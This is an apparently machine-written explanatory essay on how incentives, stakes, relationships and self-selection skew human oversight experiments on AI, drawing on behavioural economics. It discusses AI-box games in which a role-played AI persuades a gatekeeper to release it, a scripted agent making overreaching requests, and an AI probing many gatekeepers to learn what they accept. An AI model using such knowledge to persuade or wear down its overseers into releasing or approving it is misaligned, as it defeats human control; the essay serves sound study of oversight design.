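# How incentives, relationships and self-selection change the results of human oversight experiments

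## Human oversight experiments and the motives of the people in them

A human oversight experiment is a study in which people guard an AI system, check its work, attack it, or face its attempts to persuade them. Sometimes a person plays the part of the AI. Researchers run these studies because many plans for using AI safely rely on a human, and they need to watch people do the job to learn how much protection that human gives. But participants have different motives and relationships. Some stand to gain or lose by what they do, some know the other participants, and nearly all chose to take part. Any of these facts can change the results, so the results depend partly on the participants as well as on the AI system.

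### Three kinds of study

In a gatekeeping study, the participant (the gatekeeper) can approve or refuse an AI's requests or actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people supervise an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as sending mail or buying things, through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's stated goals, such as asking to read private messages or to buy a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to rule on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching ones, about 40%. The agent used no real accounts, and participants received $10 whatever they decided.

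In a persuasion study, a persuader tries to change what a persuadee thinks or does. In the first experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), persuadees rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a randomly assigned AI or human. The human persuaders included elite debaters and, as a baseline, 132 ordinary people from an online work platform. Later experiments included professional canvassers, and one of these experiments measured donations instead of opinions.

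Red-teamers try to make an AI system fail so that its developer can find and fix the fault. For example, a developer might give twenty outside testers a week with an unreleased chatbot, ask them to get it to explain how to make a poison, and count the successful attempts.

People use the results of oversight experiments to make decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to use data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval requirements. If that data includes human approvals, a lenient approver makes the agent look more reliable than it is. Persuasion results are relevant to what a developer should let a model do in conversations about politics or money, and red-team results are relevant to whether the developer should release a model.

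Weak motivation among participants can make an AI look either more dangerous or safer, depending on their role. A gatekeeper with no reason to resist may give in too easily, which makes the AI look more dangerous than it would against a motivated one. A red-teamer with no reason to try hard finds fewer faults, which makes the AI look safer.

### Why economists pay by result and psychologists often do not

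Experimental economists and psychologists have argued about motivation for decades. Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, compare how the two fields run experiments. Economists give participants a precise role and script, repeat the task so that people can learn it, pay according to performance, and almost never deceive participants. Psychologists who study judgement and decisions often follow none of these practices, and usually pay a flat fee regardless of performance or give course credit.

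Performance pay was far more common in economics experiments than in psychology experiments. Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed ten years of the *Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* and counted 186 studies in which researchers could have paid participants by result. They did so in 48, or 26%. The share was 15% without studies that had an economist among the authors and those by four psychologists known for paying this way. For economics, Hertwig and Ortmann cite a search of the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 that found no experiments without performance pay.

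The economists' main argument is that thinking takes effort and people ration it. Participants who earn the same for a careless answer as for a careful one have no financial reason to be careful, so errors in an unpaid study may show only that nobody was trying. Economists also want incentives because their theories describe people who maximise something, and a fair test has to give participants something to maximise. Money works because nearly everyone wants more of it and, unlike German chocolate cake, which is Hertwig and Ortmann's example, nobody gets full of it during a session.

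Psychologists have tended to assume that participants are cooperative and already want to do well. They also study many questions with no agreed right answer to pay for, such as how people choose a mate. One published reply to Hertwig and Ortmann, *Different perspectives of human behavior entail different experimental practices* (2001), adds that economics and psychology have different goals. Economists like payment partly because it reduces variation in the data, but psychologists may want to study the variation that comes from differences between people. This argument is somewhat persuasive for oversight studies, because if an attacker can choose which of ten guards to approach, the weakest guard matters more than the average one.

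Research on people working with AI has inherited both traditions. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with the help of an AI. Researchers reported a bonus in 52 of the papers, said nothing about pay in 8, and discussed how pay might have affected the results in only 12. Persuasion researchers, however, do seem to have accepted the economists' point when choosing human opponents for the AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites comparisons in which AI models were more persuasive than humans who had an incentive to persuade, a much stronger result than beating people with nothing to gain.

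Payment motivates participants only if they believe they will receive it, which is one reason economists avoid deception. Gneezy (2026) notes in *Experimental methods* that this trust is hard to maintain online, where the same people also take part in psychology studies that use deception and may not know which field's rules apply. A gatekeeper who doubts that a promised $50 will arrive has less at stake than the experimenter records.

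### Smith's conditions for a reward that controls behaviour

The theory behind paying by result, which Vernon Smith called induced value, comes from his work as an economist; he shared the 2002 Nobel prize for his work on experiments. Suppose an experimenter promises a buyer $3.75 for a token that is otherwise worthless. If the buyer gets it for $3.00, the profit is 75 cents. The experimenter knows what the token is worth to the buyer without knowing anything about the buyer's tastes.

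The mathematics is short. Let M(a) be the money that a participant earns by action a, and let U(M) be how much the participant values that money. The experimenter can't observe U. But if U always rises with M, then the action with the highest U(M(a)) is also the action with the highest M(a), whatever the exact shape of U. Three conditions have to hold for this to work, and Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, lists them as follows:

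- **Nonsatiation.** Participants always prefer more of the reward to less.
- **Saliency.** The reward depends on what the participant does, and the participant understands how. A fee for showing up fails this condition.
- **Dominance.** The reward is large enough to outweigh other motives, such as the effort of thinking.

The $10 payment in Yan's study meets nonsatiation but fails saliency. A participant who blocked every overreaching action earned the same as one who approved them all, so there was no reward for good guarding that could outweigh other motives. Participants still distinguished between actions. Among those who ruled on every action, 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Something other than money was guiding them, but the study can't establish how strong it was or whether it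 would have held up against a skilled persuader.

Smith acknowledged in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (1980) that participants may also care about the process of deciding, the outcome itself, and what other people receive. These motives interfere with a study of markets, so he recommended keeping each person's earnings private to reduce the effects of envy and generosity. Gneezy objects that in studies of moral or social behaviour, these motives are often what is being studied. The objection applies to experiments on gatekeepers. A real guard has a sense of duty and may have a relationship with whoever is asking, and an experiment no longer measures the effects of either if it pays enough to outweigh them or removes them with anonymity.

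### Personal stake and scenario stake

A personal stake is what the participant really gains or loses by the choice, such as money or status. A scenario stake is what is at risk only inside the story the participant is asked to imagine. The two can differ greatly in size. In the AI-box games, one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. The scenario stake is the release of an intelligence greater than any human's. In the two games Yudkowsky described in 2002, the personal stake was $10 in one and $20 in the other, which the AI player would pay the gatekeeper for refusing to release the AI. His rules allowed no other real-world stakes.

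A stake that exists only in the scenario may not motivate people as a personal one would. In a 1976 passage that Gneezy quotes, Smith wrote that values induced by role-play are likely to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs". By 1980 Smith granted that role-play could be useful and informative, but he still expected its results to depend more on who ran the experiment, who took part and how complicated the task was. On this view, telling a gatekeeper that the world is at risk has some effect, but the effect varies from person to person and the experimenter can't control it.

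Adding money is also an imperfect fix. A bet on keeping the AI confined rewards refusal whatever happens in the story, so a gatekeeper who becomes convinced that release would be best for the imagined world still loses money by acting on that belief. The game then tests whether the argument is convincing enough to outweigh a $10 loss, rather than whether it convinces at all. Real guards would have plenty to lose by releasing a dangerous system, but some might also have something to gain, which a one-sided bet leaves out.

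Stakes raise two separate problems. First, people behave differently when they have more at stake, which an experimenter can measure by assigning stakes at random. Second, results at one stake may not apply at another. If every participant had a stake of $10, the result may be accurate for $10 and contain no information about a guard who could lose a career. Adding more participants at the same stake would not fix this.

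Smith (2002) argues in *Method in Experiment* that any experiment tests its main hypothesis together with assumptions that go unstated until reviewers dispute them, such as that the payoffs are "adequate" and the participants "relevant". When a gatekeeper lets the AI out, the cause may therefore be a persuasive AI, an inadequate payoff or an unrepresentative gatekeeper. But Smith was not much impressed by the bare complaint that an experiment is unrealistic. In his 1980 chapter, he asked whether the unrealistic feature is part of the theory under test, and whether any evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that it matters. The size of the stake is part of the theory here, since any sensible account of why gatekeepers hold out will include what they stand to lose. It is harder to establish whether outside evidence suggests that stake size matters. Even for simple games about dividing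 money, Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) found no consistent answer in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*.

### A simple model of yielding

The following model is an illustration. The numbers are invented, and its only purpose is to show how the motives can combine. A gatekeeper yields when

A + R > S + D

where A is the pull of the argument, R the pull of the relationship with whoever is asking, S the personal stake in refusing, and D the sense of duty. All four are in dollars, so an argument with a pull of 30 is one that the gatekeeper would give up as much as $30 to go along with, if nothing else mattered. Take an argument of 30, a duty of 15, a relationship of 0 with a stranger and 40 with a friend.

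| Who asks | Stake | Argument + relationship | Stake + duty | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger | 10 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 10 + 15 = 25 | Yields |
| Stranger | 50 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 50 + 15 = 65 | Refuses |
| Friend | 50 | 30 + 40 = 70 | 50 + 15 = 65 | Yields |

The gatekeeper switches at a stake of A + R − D, which is $15 against a stranger and $55 against a friend. A stake that looks high enough in a study of strangers can therefore be too low among colleagues.

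An observer can also learn very little about the argument from a single result. Suppose a friend asks at a stake of 10 and has no argument, so A is 0. The left side is 40, the right side is 25, and the gatekeeper still yields. An observer who knew only the outcome might credit the AI player with great persuasive skill. Comparing a friend at a stake of 10 with a stranger at a stake of 50 would not show why the gatekeeper yielded, because relationship and stake change together and are therefore confounded. In this example, either change alone would have been enough to turn a refusal into a yes.

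The model treats the four terms as independent, but they probably aren't. A larger stake can make a gatekeeper think harder, which makes bad arguments less persuasive and may make good ones more persuasive. It can also make the gatekeeper suspicious. Gneezy describes a study in which offering residents generous compensation for hosting a nuclear waste site made them less willing to accept the site, because the size of the offer suggested serious danger. A gatekeeper who hears of a $5,000 bonus for refusing may likewise expect something very persuasive. Money can also weaken the gatekeeper's sense of duty by turning a responsibility into a transaction.

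Self-selection, the process by which people decide for themselves whether to take part, determines which values of A, R, S and D enter the sample, though it has no term of its own in the inequality. Yudkowsky, for example, would play only against people who favoured confining an AI and said they could not imagine one persuading them, and there is no reason to expect their A, R, S and D to match those of a random employee. Suppose that half of a population has a duty of 15 and the other half a duty of 60, and that a stranger makes the same argument to everyone at a stake of 10. The low-duty half yields (30 against 25) and the high-duty half refuses (30 against 70), so the true rate of yielding is 50%. If the low-duty people are keener to sign up and make up 80% of the volunteers, the study would find a rate of 80%. At a stake of 50, nobody in either half yields, so the same sample would give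 the correct rate of 0%.

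## What larger stakes change and what they leave alone

People respond to money less predictably than in the simple model of yielding, where a large enough stake always produces a refusal. Larger stakes make people think for longer, but seldom make them much better at hard problems. Larger stakes also make people less willing to give up money for a principle, such as by turning down an unfair offer, and have sometimes increased honesty and sometimes reduced it. The evidence comes from experiments without AI systems, so it applies to oversight only by analogy. Its advantage is that some experimenters offered a month's income or more, far more than the bets in Yudkowsky's AI-box games.

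### When pay improves performance

Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 studies of performance pay. As Gneezy recounts, their most common finding was that pay had no effect on average performance. It helped most in judgement and decision tasks. Even where the average did not change, answers often clustered more closely around the best one.

Camerer and Hogarth explain this by comparing thinking with production. A good answer needs effort and skill, just as a factory needs labour and capital. Pay can increase effort within minutes, but it can't teach a participant statistics during a one-hour session. Pay should therefore help when more effort would improve the answer and the participant already has the skill to use it.

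In symbols, let performance P depend on effort e and skill k, and let w be the payment for a good result. With skill fixed for the session, an extra dollar changes performance by

dP/dw = (∂P/∂e) × (de/dw)

Here de/dw is the extra effort that the dollar buys, and ∂P/∂e is how much that effort improves performance. If either is zero, the extra pay doesn't improve performance. Suppose a reviewer has to find one forbidden command in 200 lines of an AI agent's activity log. A bored reviewer who skims would be more likely to find it by reading every line, and a bonus might get them to do so. A reviewer who can't read the programming language wouldn't do any better by spending more time on the log.

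Other reviews that Gneezy cites suggest that pay often has no effect. One found that pay improved performance in about half of the studies, and another found no relation between pay and the quality of performance. In Hertwig and Ortmann's collection of 186 studies, only ten systematically compared paid with unpaid participants, and five of those found no significant main effect of pay.

The spread of answers may matter more for oversight than the average does. If pay only gets the few inattentive participants to concentrate, it hardly changes the average, but it improves the weakest overseers.

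### A month's income for a right answer

Most of this evidence compares no pay with fairly small sums, so people might still reason well if the sums were big enough. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could cover very large bonuses. Each student answered two questions for a flat fee, then two on a different topic for a possible bonus. The computer picked one of the last two at random, and a correct answer to it earned either 130 Kenyan shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 ($130), depending on the session. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings.

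The questions covered four well-known errors of reasoning. One is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how rare something is. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that a test flags 80% of the women who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. For a woman with a positive test, the chance of cancer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

or about 8%, but most people guess far higher. The cognitive reflection test has questions with a tempting wrong answer: a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 shillings, not 10. The Wason task asks which cards a person must turn over to check a rule such as "every even-numbered card is green on the back". For base rates and the Wason task, Enke and colleagues used both an abstract version and one closer to everyday life. The last error, anchoring, is letting an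 irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it.

| Task | Correct at $1.30 | Correct at $130 | Seconds per question at $1.30 | Seconds at $130 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive reflection | 38% | 48% | 157 | 213 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 8% | 303 | 445 |
| Base rates, everyday | 25% | 33% | 369 | 560 |
| Wason task, abstract | 19% | 14% | 175 | 227 |
| Wason task, everyday | 59% | 62% | 106 | 135 |

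A bonus of $130 made students spend about 40% longer on a question than a bonus of $1.30, but only the gain in cognitive reflection was statistically significant. The larger bonus didn't reduce anchoring. Raising the irrelevant number by 10 raised the average estimate by about 5 at both levels of pay. The sample was large enough to rule out gains above 3 or 4 percentage points in the abstract tasks and above 14 to 18 points in the others.

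These results differed from the forecasts that Enke and colleagues collected from 45 researchers who run such experiments and 23 Harvard students. On average, the forecasters expected performance to improve by about 25% from no pay to standard pay and by another 25% from standard to very high pay.

Students spent about as long on a question for no pay as for $1.30, but this comparison is weaker than the one between the two bonuses. The unpaid questions always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the result.

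The pattern fits Camerer and Hogarth's account. Anyone who stops to check the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question can solve it, so extra effort helps. But someone who has never learned Bayes' rule, the formula behind the cancer calculation, can't make up for that by trying harder. Across the tasks, an additional minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy.

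This result weakens the hope that a larger personal stake would help gatekeepers see through bad arguments. A larger stake may help against an argument that relies on a hasty reply, but if the argument hides an error about probabilities, a well-paid gatekeeper may just take longer to accept it. However, the students worked alone on short puzzles and could not prepare. A guard whose career depends on the job can train for months and consult colleagues, so over a long period a high stake can increase skill as well as effort.

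### How pay can backfire

In "Pay enough or don't pay at all", Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave people IQ test questions and paid them nothing, a small amount or a larger amount for performance. Among those who were paid, the larger payment worked better, but people on the small payment did worse than those who got nothing. The drop is an example of crowding out, in which an outside reward weakens the reasons people already had for doing something. An unpaid participant may try hard out of curiosity or goodwill. Gneezy suggests that a tiny payment can make the task seem unimportant, or turn a favour into a transaction.

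Performance can therefore fall when a small payment is introduced, then rise as the payment grows. In the model of yielding, suppose a gatekeeper has a sense of duty of 15 and no money at stake. If a $2 bonus for refusing cuts that sense of duty to 8, total resistance falls from 15 to 10. A researcher who tested only that bonus might conclude that paying gatekeepers is harmful, while another who tested $100 might conclude the opposite, and both could have accurate data.

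Very large payments carry a different risk, because they can make people perform worse. Ariely and co-authors (2009) offered low, moderate and very high rewards for tasks that needed creativity, memory or motor skill, such as fitting pieces into a frame, memorising sequences and throwing darts. On some of the tasks, people did worse when they could earn the most. Psychologists call this choking under pressure. One explanation is that people under pressure start to monitor actions they normally perform automatically, which disrupts those actions. Another is that too much arousal makes it hard to focus.

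Enke and colleagues found no significant decline in performance when the bonus exceeded a month's income. The difference may lie in the tasks, since their students could reason for as long as they liked. A gatekeeper in a live argument has to remember what the other side has said and improvise a reply, so choking seems more likely there than for someone reading a log at their own pace. That is a guess that an experiment would have to test.

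### Flat fees and imaginary stakes

Gneezy thinks economists pay participants by result too automatically, though he doesn't want them to stop. The journal *Experimental Economics* considers only papers whose experiments use incentives, even when the payment rule is harder to understand than the task. He cites a test of a popular payment rule for reporting beliefs. In theory the rule was incentive-compatible, meaning that participants would do best by reporting what they really believed. Participants knew the true probabilities, so the experimenters could check their reports. When the instructions explained the incentives in detail, more than 40% of reports were wrong and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters left out the numerical details of the incentives.

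Gneezy grants that economists' strict methods have served them well, citing a replication rate of 61% for economics experiments compared with 36% in psychology. Payment is only one of several differences between the two fields, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to payment.

In common tests of risk-taking, a flat fee seems to work nearly as well as payment by result. Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, gave four of these tests to 838 private investors, 251 professional investors and 638 students. Some participants received a fixed fee and made imaginary choices, while others also received the result of one choice picked at random. Risk-taking did not differ significantly between the two conditions in 10 of 12 comparisons (four tests in three groups). In the other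 two, both on the same test, real payoffs made professionals and students slightly more cautious, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Real payoffs made no systematic difference to how long people thought, how many dropped out or how many gave inconsistent answers.

Investors could win at most €60, and students played for a quarter of the investors' amounts. Holt and Laury (2002) used larger stakes in the same test that produced the two exceptions. They started with prizes below $4 and multiplied them by 20, 50 and 90. People became much more cautious as the real prizes grew, but their behaviour barely changed when imaginary prizes grew by the same factors.

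A flat fee can therefore substitute fairly well for a small real stake but poorly for a large one. The stakes described in an oversight experiment's scenario resemble the imaginary prizes. Telling a gatekeeper that a billion lives are at risk instead of a million may have very little effect, even if a real bonus 90 times larger would have a large one.

Hackethal and colleagues warn against applying their result beyond tests of risk. When choices have no real consequences, people tend to overstate how altruistic, cooperative and patient they are. People would also like to think they'd hold out against a dangerous AI, so a gatekeeper with nothing at stake may resist more than a real guard would. The gatekeeper may also resist less, because nothing depends on the outcome, and it's hard to know in advance which effect is larger.

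### The ultimatum and dictator games

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way; otherwise, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the proposer decides the split alone and the other person has to accept it.

People who cared only about money would offer almost nothing in the ultimatum game, accept even a tiny offer, and give nothing in the dictator game. Proposers in industrialised societies offer 40% to 50% of the money on average in the ultimatum game. They give about 28% in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer. Responders in the ultimatum game often reject offers below 20% or 30%.

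Like a guard offered a bribe, the responder has to turn down money to act on principle, giving up $2 out of $10 to punish unfairness. In Yudkowsky's bet, by contrast, the gatekeeper earned money by refusing. Raising the stakes would therefore strengthen the resolve of a gatekeeper who has bet on refusing and weaken that of one who has received a tempting offer, so a claim about "high stakes" is hard to interpret without knowing whether the money rewards refusing or giving in.

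Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons of stake size from 21 papers, with 3,233 participants. They included only games played for real money, and left out those in which players had earned the money or the responder didn't know how much money was being split. Their measure, Cohen's d, is the average share offered at low stakes minus the average share at high stakes, divided by the standard deviation. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

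For the ultimatum game, d was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.14, so proposers offered practically the same share whatever the stakes. For the dictator game, d was 0.14, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.27. If the standard deviation of gifts were 20 percentage points, an effect of this size would reduce the average gift from 28% to about 25%. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether stakes matter more in the dictator game.

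Most of the stakes were modest. The median high stake was $100 in the ultimatum game and only $20 in the dictator game. Larney and colleagues also fitted a line to the dictator results, where r is the high stake divided by the low one:

d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(r)

On the fitted line, multiplying the stakes by 10 gives a d of about 0.2, and multiplying them by 100 gives about 0.44. The line is based on 18 comparisons, few of them with very large differences in stakes, and the trend was significant only on a one-sided test.

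### Why offers stay put while rejections vanish

The meta-analysis covers only proposers, and responders behave very differently. In *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tested how responders react to unfair offers when the sums are large. Proposers rarely make very unfair offers in normal ultimatum games, so the instructions explained why a low offer could be profitable. As a result, 88% of offers were below 30% of the money. The 458 participants lived in eight Indian villages, and each pair divided 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees ($0.41 to $410). The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of wages.

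Responders became much less willing to reject offers as the stakes grew. Karagözoğlu and Urhan give the rejection rates for one condition of the experiment as 46%, 36%, 20% and 0%, from the smallest stake to the largest. For the experiment as a whole, a blog summary, *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), gives one rejection in 24 offers at the top stake and more than one in four at the stake below. The fall is steep, but one in 24 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 20%, so the data can't establish that rejections disappear. People still rejected unfair offers when the stake was $41, about a month's income there.

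These findings fit with those of Larney and colleagues because proposers and responders face different decisions. A responder who rejects a 20% offer gives up a certain $2 when the stake is $10 and a certain $200 when it is $1,000, so a larger stake makes rejection more expensive. For a proposer, a larger stake gives reasons both to lower the offer and to raise it. Offering 40% of $1,000 instead of 20% costs an extra $200, which is a reason to offer less. But if the responder rejects the 20% offer, the proposer loses $800, which is a reason to offer more. The two reasons can roughly cancel out, leaving the average offer about the same.

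In one experiment with stakes of $10 and $100, responders rejected only one of 39 offers because almost all the offers were generous, so the study couldn't show whether high stakes make people accept unfair offers. Similarly, if the AI in a gatekeeping experiment never makes a tempting request, the gatekeepers will look firm whatever the stakes.

Proposers may adjust their offers with experience. When Slonim and Roth (1998) had people in Slovakia play ten rounds against different opponents, responders rejected about 26% of offers below half when the stake was 2.5 hours' wages, and about 14% when it was 62.5 hours' wages. Proposers slowly lowered their offers over the rounds only when the stakes were high. An AI that tries many times with many gatekeepers might likewise learn what they will accept, so results from a single encounter may be too reassuring.

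In a brain-imaging study of 28 people in China, Zhou and co-authors (2014) found that higher stakes made participants less likely to reject unfair offers when the proposer was a human, but not when it was a computer. One study of this size is far from enough to establish that people respond differently to stakes when they deal with machines, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that a gatekeeper will treat an AI's offer as they would a person's.

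### Generosity that disappears at a higher price

In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021) asked Spanish students how much of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. The students committed before the draw, without knowing their chances of winning. On average, they pledged 48% of a €5 prize, 26% of a €100 prize and 22% of a €1,000 prize. Averages like these can hide which people change their behavior as the stakes rise.

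Much of the decline came from people who gave everything away. Their share of the sample fell by about 30 percentage points between the €5 and €1,000 prizes, to 2%. The share who split the prize equally stayed near 10% throughout. The share who gave nothing was 21% at €5, 35% at €100 and 18% at €1,000. Brañas-Garza and colleagues couldn't explain the higher share at €100. They ran that version online during the first week of Spain's Covid lockdown and the other two in classrooms, so the €100 result is less comparable.

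This suggests that some people hold a principle at almost any price while others hold it only when it costs them little, and that a low-stakes experiment can't distinguish the two groups. A gatekeeper who refuses to give in at a cost of $5 could belong to either. Testing the same people at several stakes would separate the groups, as long as they didn't just repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

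Imaginary stakes can at least show the direction of such changes. Straub and Murnighan (1995) asked people for the smallest offer they would accept, and the average was 20% of sums between $10 and $100, 16.6% of an imaginary $1,000 and 10.5% of an imaginary $1,000,000. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* (Novakova and Flegr, 2013) surveyed 524 biology students about sums from roughly $1 to $10,000 and also found that minimum acceptable offers varied with the stake. But Cameron (1999) found in Indonesia that people were less likely to accept low offers when the money was imaginary than when it was real. People seem to know that a large sum would tempt them to accept a low offer, but to underestimate how strongly.

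### Honesty when lying pays more

Honesty matters in oversight experiments because participants often report on themselves. A red-teamer may describe how they broke a system, and a gatekeeper may say they have read a file. Economists usually study honesty with a die. The participant rolls it in private, reports the number and is paid according to the report. The experimenter can't tell whether any one person lied, but can compare the group's reports with how often each number should come up.

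Suppose that only a five wins the prize. If everyone is honest, about one in six people will report a five. If a share q reports it and nobody who rolled a five denies it, the share of liars among those who rolled something else is

(q − 1/6) / (5/6)

With 40% of people reporting a five, for example, 28% of those who had a reason to lie did so.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies of this type, covering more than 44,000 participants. People gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The potential gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and its size made almost no difference to the average report.

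In *Incentives and Cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) compared the usual die-roll game with a version in which participants first thought of a number, then rolled the die and said whether it matched. Even a hidden camera could not expose a lie in this version, because only the participant knew the number. With the secret number, people lied more as the reward grew, but in the usual game they didn't. A likely reason is that a larger prize in the usual game makes lying more tempting but also makes a winning report look more suspicious, and these two effects can cancel out, as with ultimatum offers.

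So paying red-teamers more for each reported success won't necessarily lead to more false reports if they think someone may check. A large bounty would be riskier if nobody could check.

Outside the laboratory, more money has even made people more honest. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019), assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other institutions in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case with the owner's contact details inside. Staff contacted the owner of about 40% of the wallets with no money and 51% of those with about $13. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where some wallets held about $94, the rates were 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. The staff didn't know they were in an experiment, so they hadn't volunteered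 for it and had no reason to please an experimenter.

This is compatible with the ultimatum game, where more money led people to drop a principle. A responder who accepts a poor share of a large sum harms nobody, whereas keeping a fuller wallet does more harm to its owner and feels more like theft. People called or emailed more often about wallets with a key inside, which was valuable only to the owner, than about wallets without one, so concern for the owner was part of the explanation.

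The wallet results also give reason to doubt that a guard's sense of duty stays fixed as the stake changes. Experimenters who raise the bribe without raising the imagined danger of the request would miss any such change.

### Effects and the stakes behind them

The table lists each effect with the range of stakes over which it was studied. Only a few of the ranges reach a month's income, and none includes a possible loss as large as a career.

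| Behaviour | Effect of larger stakes | Stakes tested | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent thinking | Rises by about 40% from standard to very high pay | $1.30 and $130, the latter more than a month's income | Enke and colleagues |
| Accuracy on reasoning problems | Rises about 10 points on cognitive reflection, with no reliable change on the rest | As above | Enke and colleagues |
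| Creative, memory and motor tasks | Can get worse at very high pay | Low, moderate and very high pay | Ariely and co-authors |
| Risk-taking, flat fee against real payoffs | Little or no change | Prizes up to €60 for investors and €15 for students | Hackethal and colleagues |
| Risk-taking as real prizes grow | Falls | Up to 90 times prizes of under $4 | Holt and Laury |
| Share offered in the ultimatum game | No change | High stakes from $10 to more than a year's income | Larney and colleagues |
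| Share given in the dictator game | Falls slightly | High stakes from $10 to 100 days' pay | Larney and colleagues |
| Rejection of unfair offers | Falls steeply, towards zero | $0.41 to $410, the latter about 1,600 hours' wages | Andersen and colleagues |
| Share of a prize pledged to charity | Falls from 48% to 22% | €5 to €1,000 | Brañas-Garza and colleagues |
| Lying about a die roll | Hardly changes on average, but rises when exposure is impossible | A few cents to $50 | Abeler and co-authors; Kajackaite and Gneezy |
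| Reporting a lost wallet | Rises from 46% to 72% in three countries | $0 to about $94 | Cohn and co-authors |

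## How existing relationships change trust, generosity and compliance

In the model of yielding, a friend's request had a pull of $40 and a stranger's had none, with no account of what made up the $40. A relationship can affect a decision in at least four ways. People care about their friends. They expect to deal with them again, so a favour today may be returned later. They know something of a friend's character, which gives them grounds for trust or distrust. They also fear the social consequences of refusing, such as an awkward silence or a lost friendship.

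Experimental procedures often block only some of these routes. If a gatekeeper can hide a refusal from the friend who asked, the friend can't resent it, but the gatekeeper still cares about the friend. Two experiments with friends can therefore test different things. Most of the evidence comes from research on social distance, which is how remote two people are from each other, from anonymous strangers to close friends.

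### What anonymity does to generosity

In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the split, so fear of rejection can't explain a gift. In 1996 Hoffman, McCabe and Smith used the game to test whether people give more when someone might find out what they gave. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, a teaching summary, describes the procedure. Dictators sat in one room and recipients in another. In the strictest version, each dictator took an envelope to a private corner, kept as many of its ten $1 bills as they liked and replaced them with blank slips, so every envelope stayed equally thick. Two of the 14 envelopes held only blank slips from the start, so even if every recipient got nothing, the experimenters couldn't conclude that every dictator had been selfish.

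The other three versions weakened this protection step by step. The first dropped the blank envelopes and the paid monitor who checked the procedure. In the next, the experimenters could see who had given what. In the last, dictators wrote their decision on a form and collected their money from the experimenter in person. Gifts rose as anonymity weakened, although most pairs of versions did not differ significantly. In a later reply to critics, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1999) reported that under the strict procedure more than 60% of dictators kept everything and none gave away half.

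The recipient was an unknown student in every version of the dictator game, so the versions mainly changed the social distance between the dictator and the experimenter. Hoffman and colleagues attributed the results to habit. They argued that people in daily life expect others to remember how they were treated, and that participants bring this expectation into the laboratory even when nobody there can return the favor.

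Bohnet and Frey (1999), in a comment on that experiment, argued that this explanation applies the idea of reciprocity too broadly. They had first-year economics students in Zurich divide 13 Swiss francs (about $10), and varied what the two players knew about each other. Most of the students were in their second week at the university and had not met. Some pairs stayed anonymous. Some dictators saw their recipient hold up a number, and others also heard the recipient's name, home town, planned subject and hobbies. In the last group, both players stood and looked at each other in silence for a few seconds.

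| What the players knew | Dictators | Average share given | Gave exactly half | Gave nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 39 | 26% | 25% | 28% |
| Dictator saw recipient | 18 | 35% | 39% | 11% |
| Dictator saw recipient and heard personal details | 25 | 52% | 16% | 0% |
| Both saw each other | 18 | 50% | 71% | 0% |

The averages in the last two rows are almost the same, but the gifts were spread differently. When both players could recognise each other, most dictators gave exactly half, which students in the same pool had most often called fair. These dictators seem to have been following a rule because someone might hold them to it. When only the dictator had information, the recipient could never find out who had been kind or mean. Gifts then varied widely, which Bohnet and Frey take as a sign of sympathy with a particular person. Just seeing the recipient made no significant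 difference, though with 18 dictators the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

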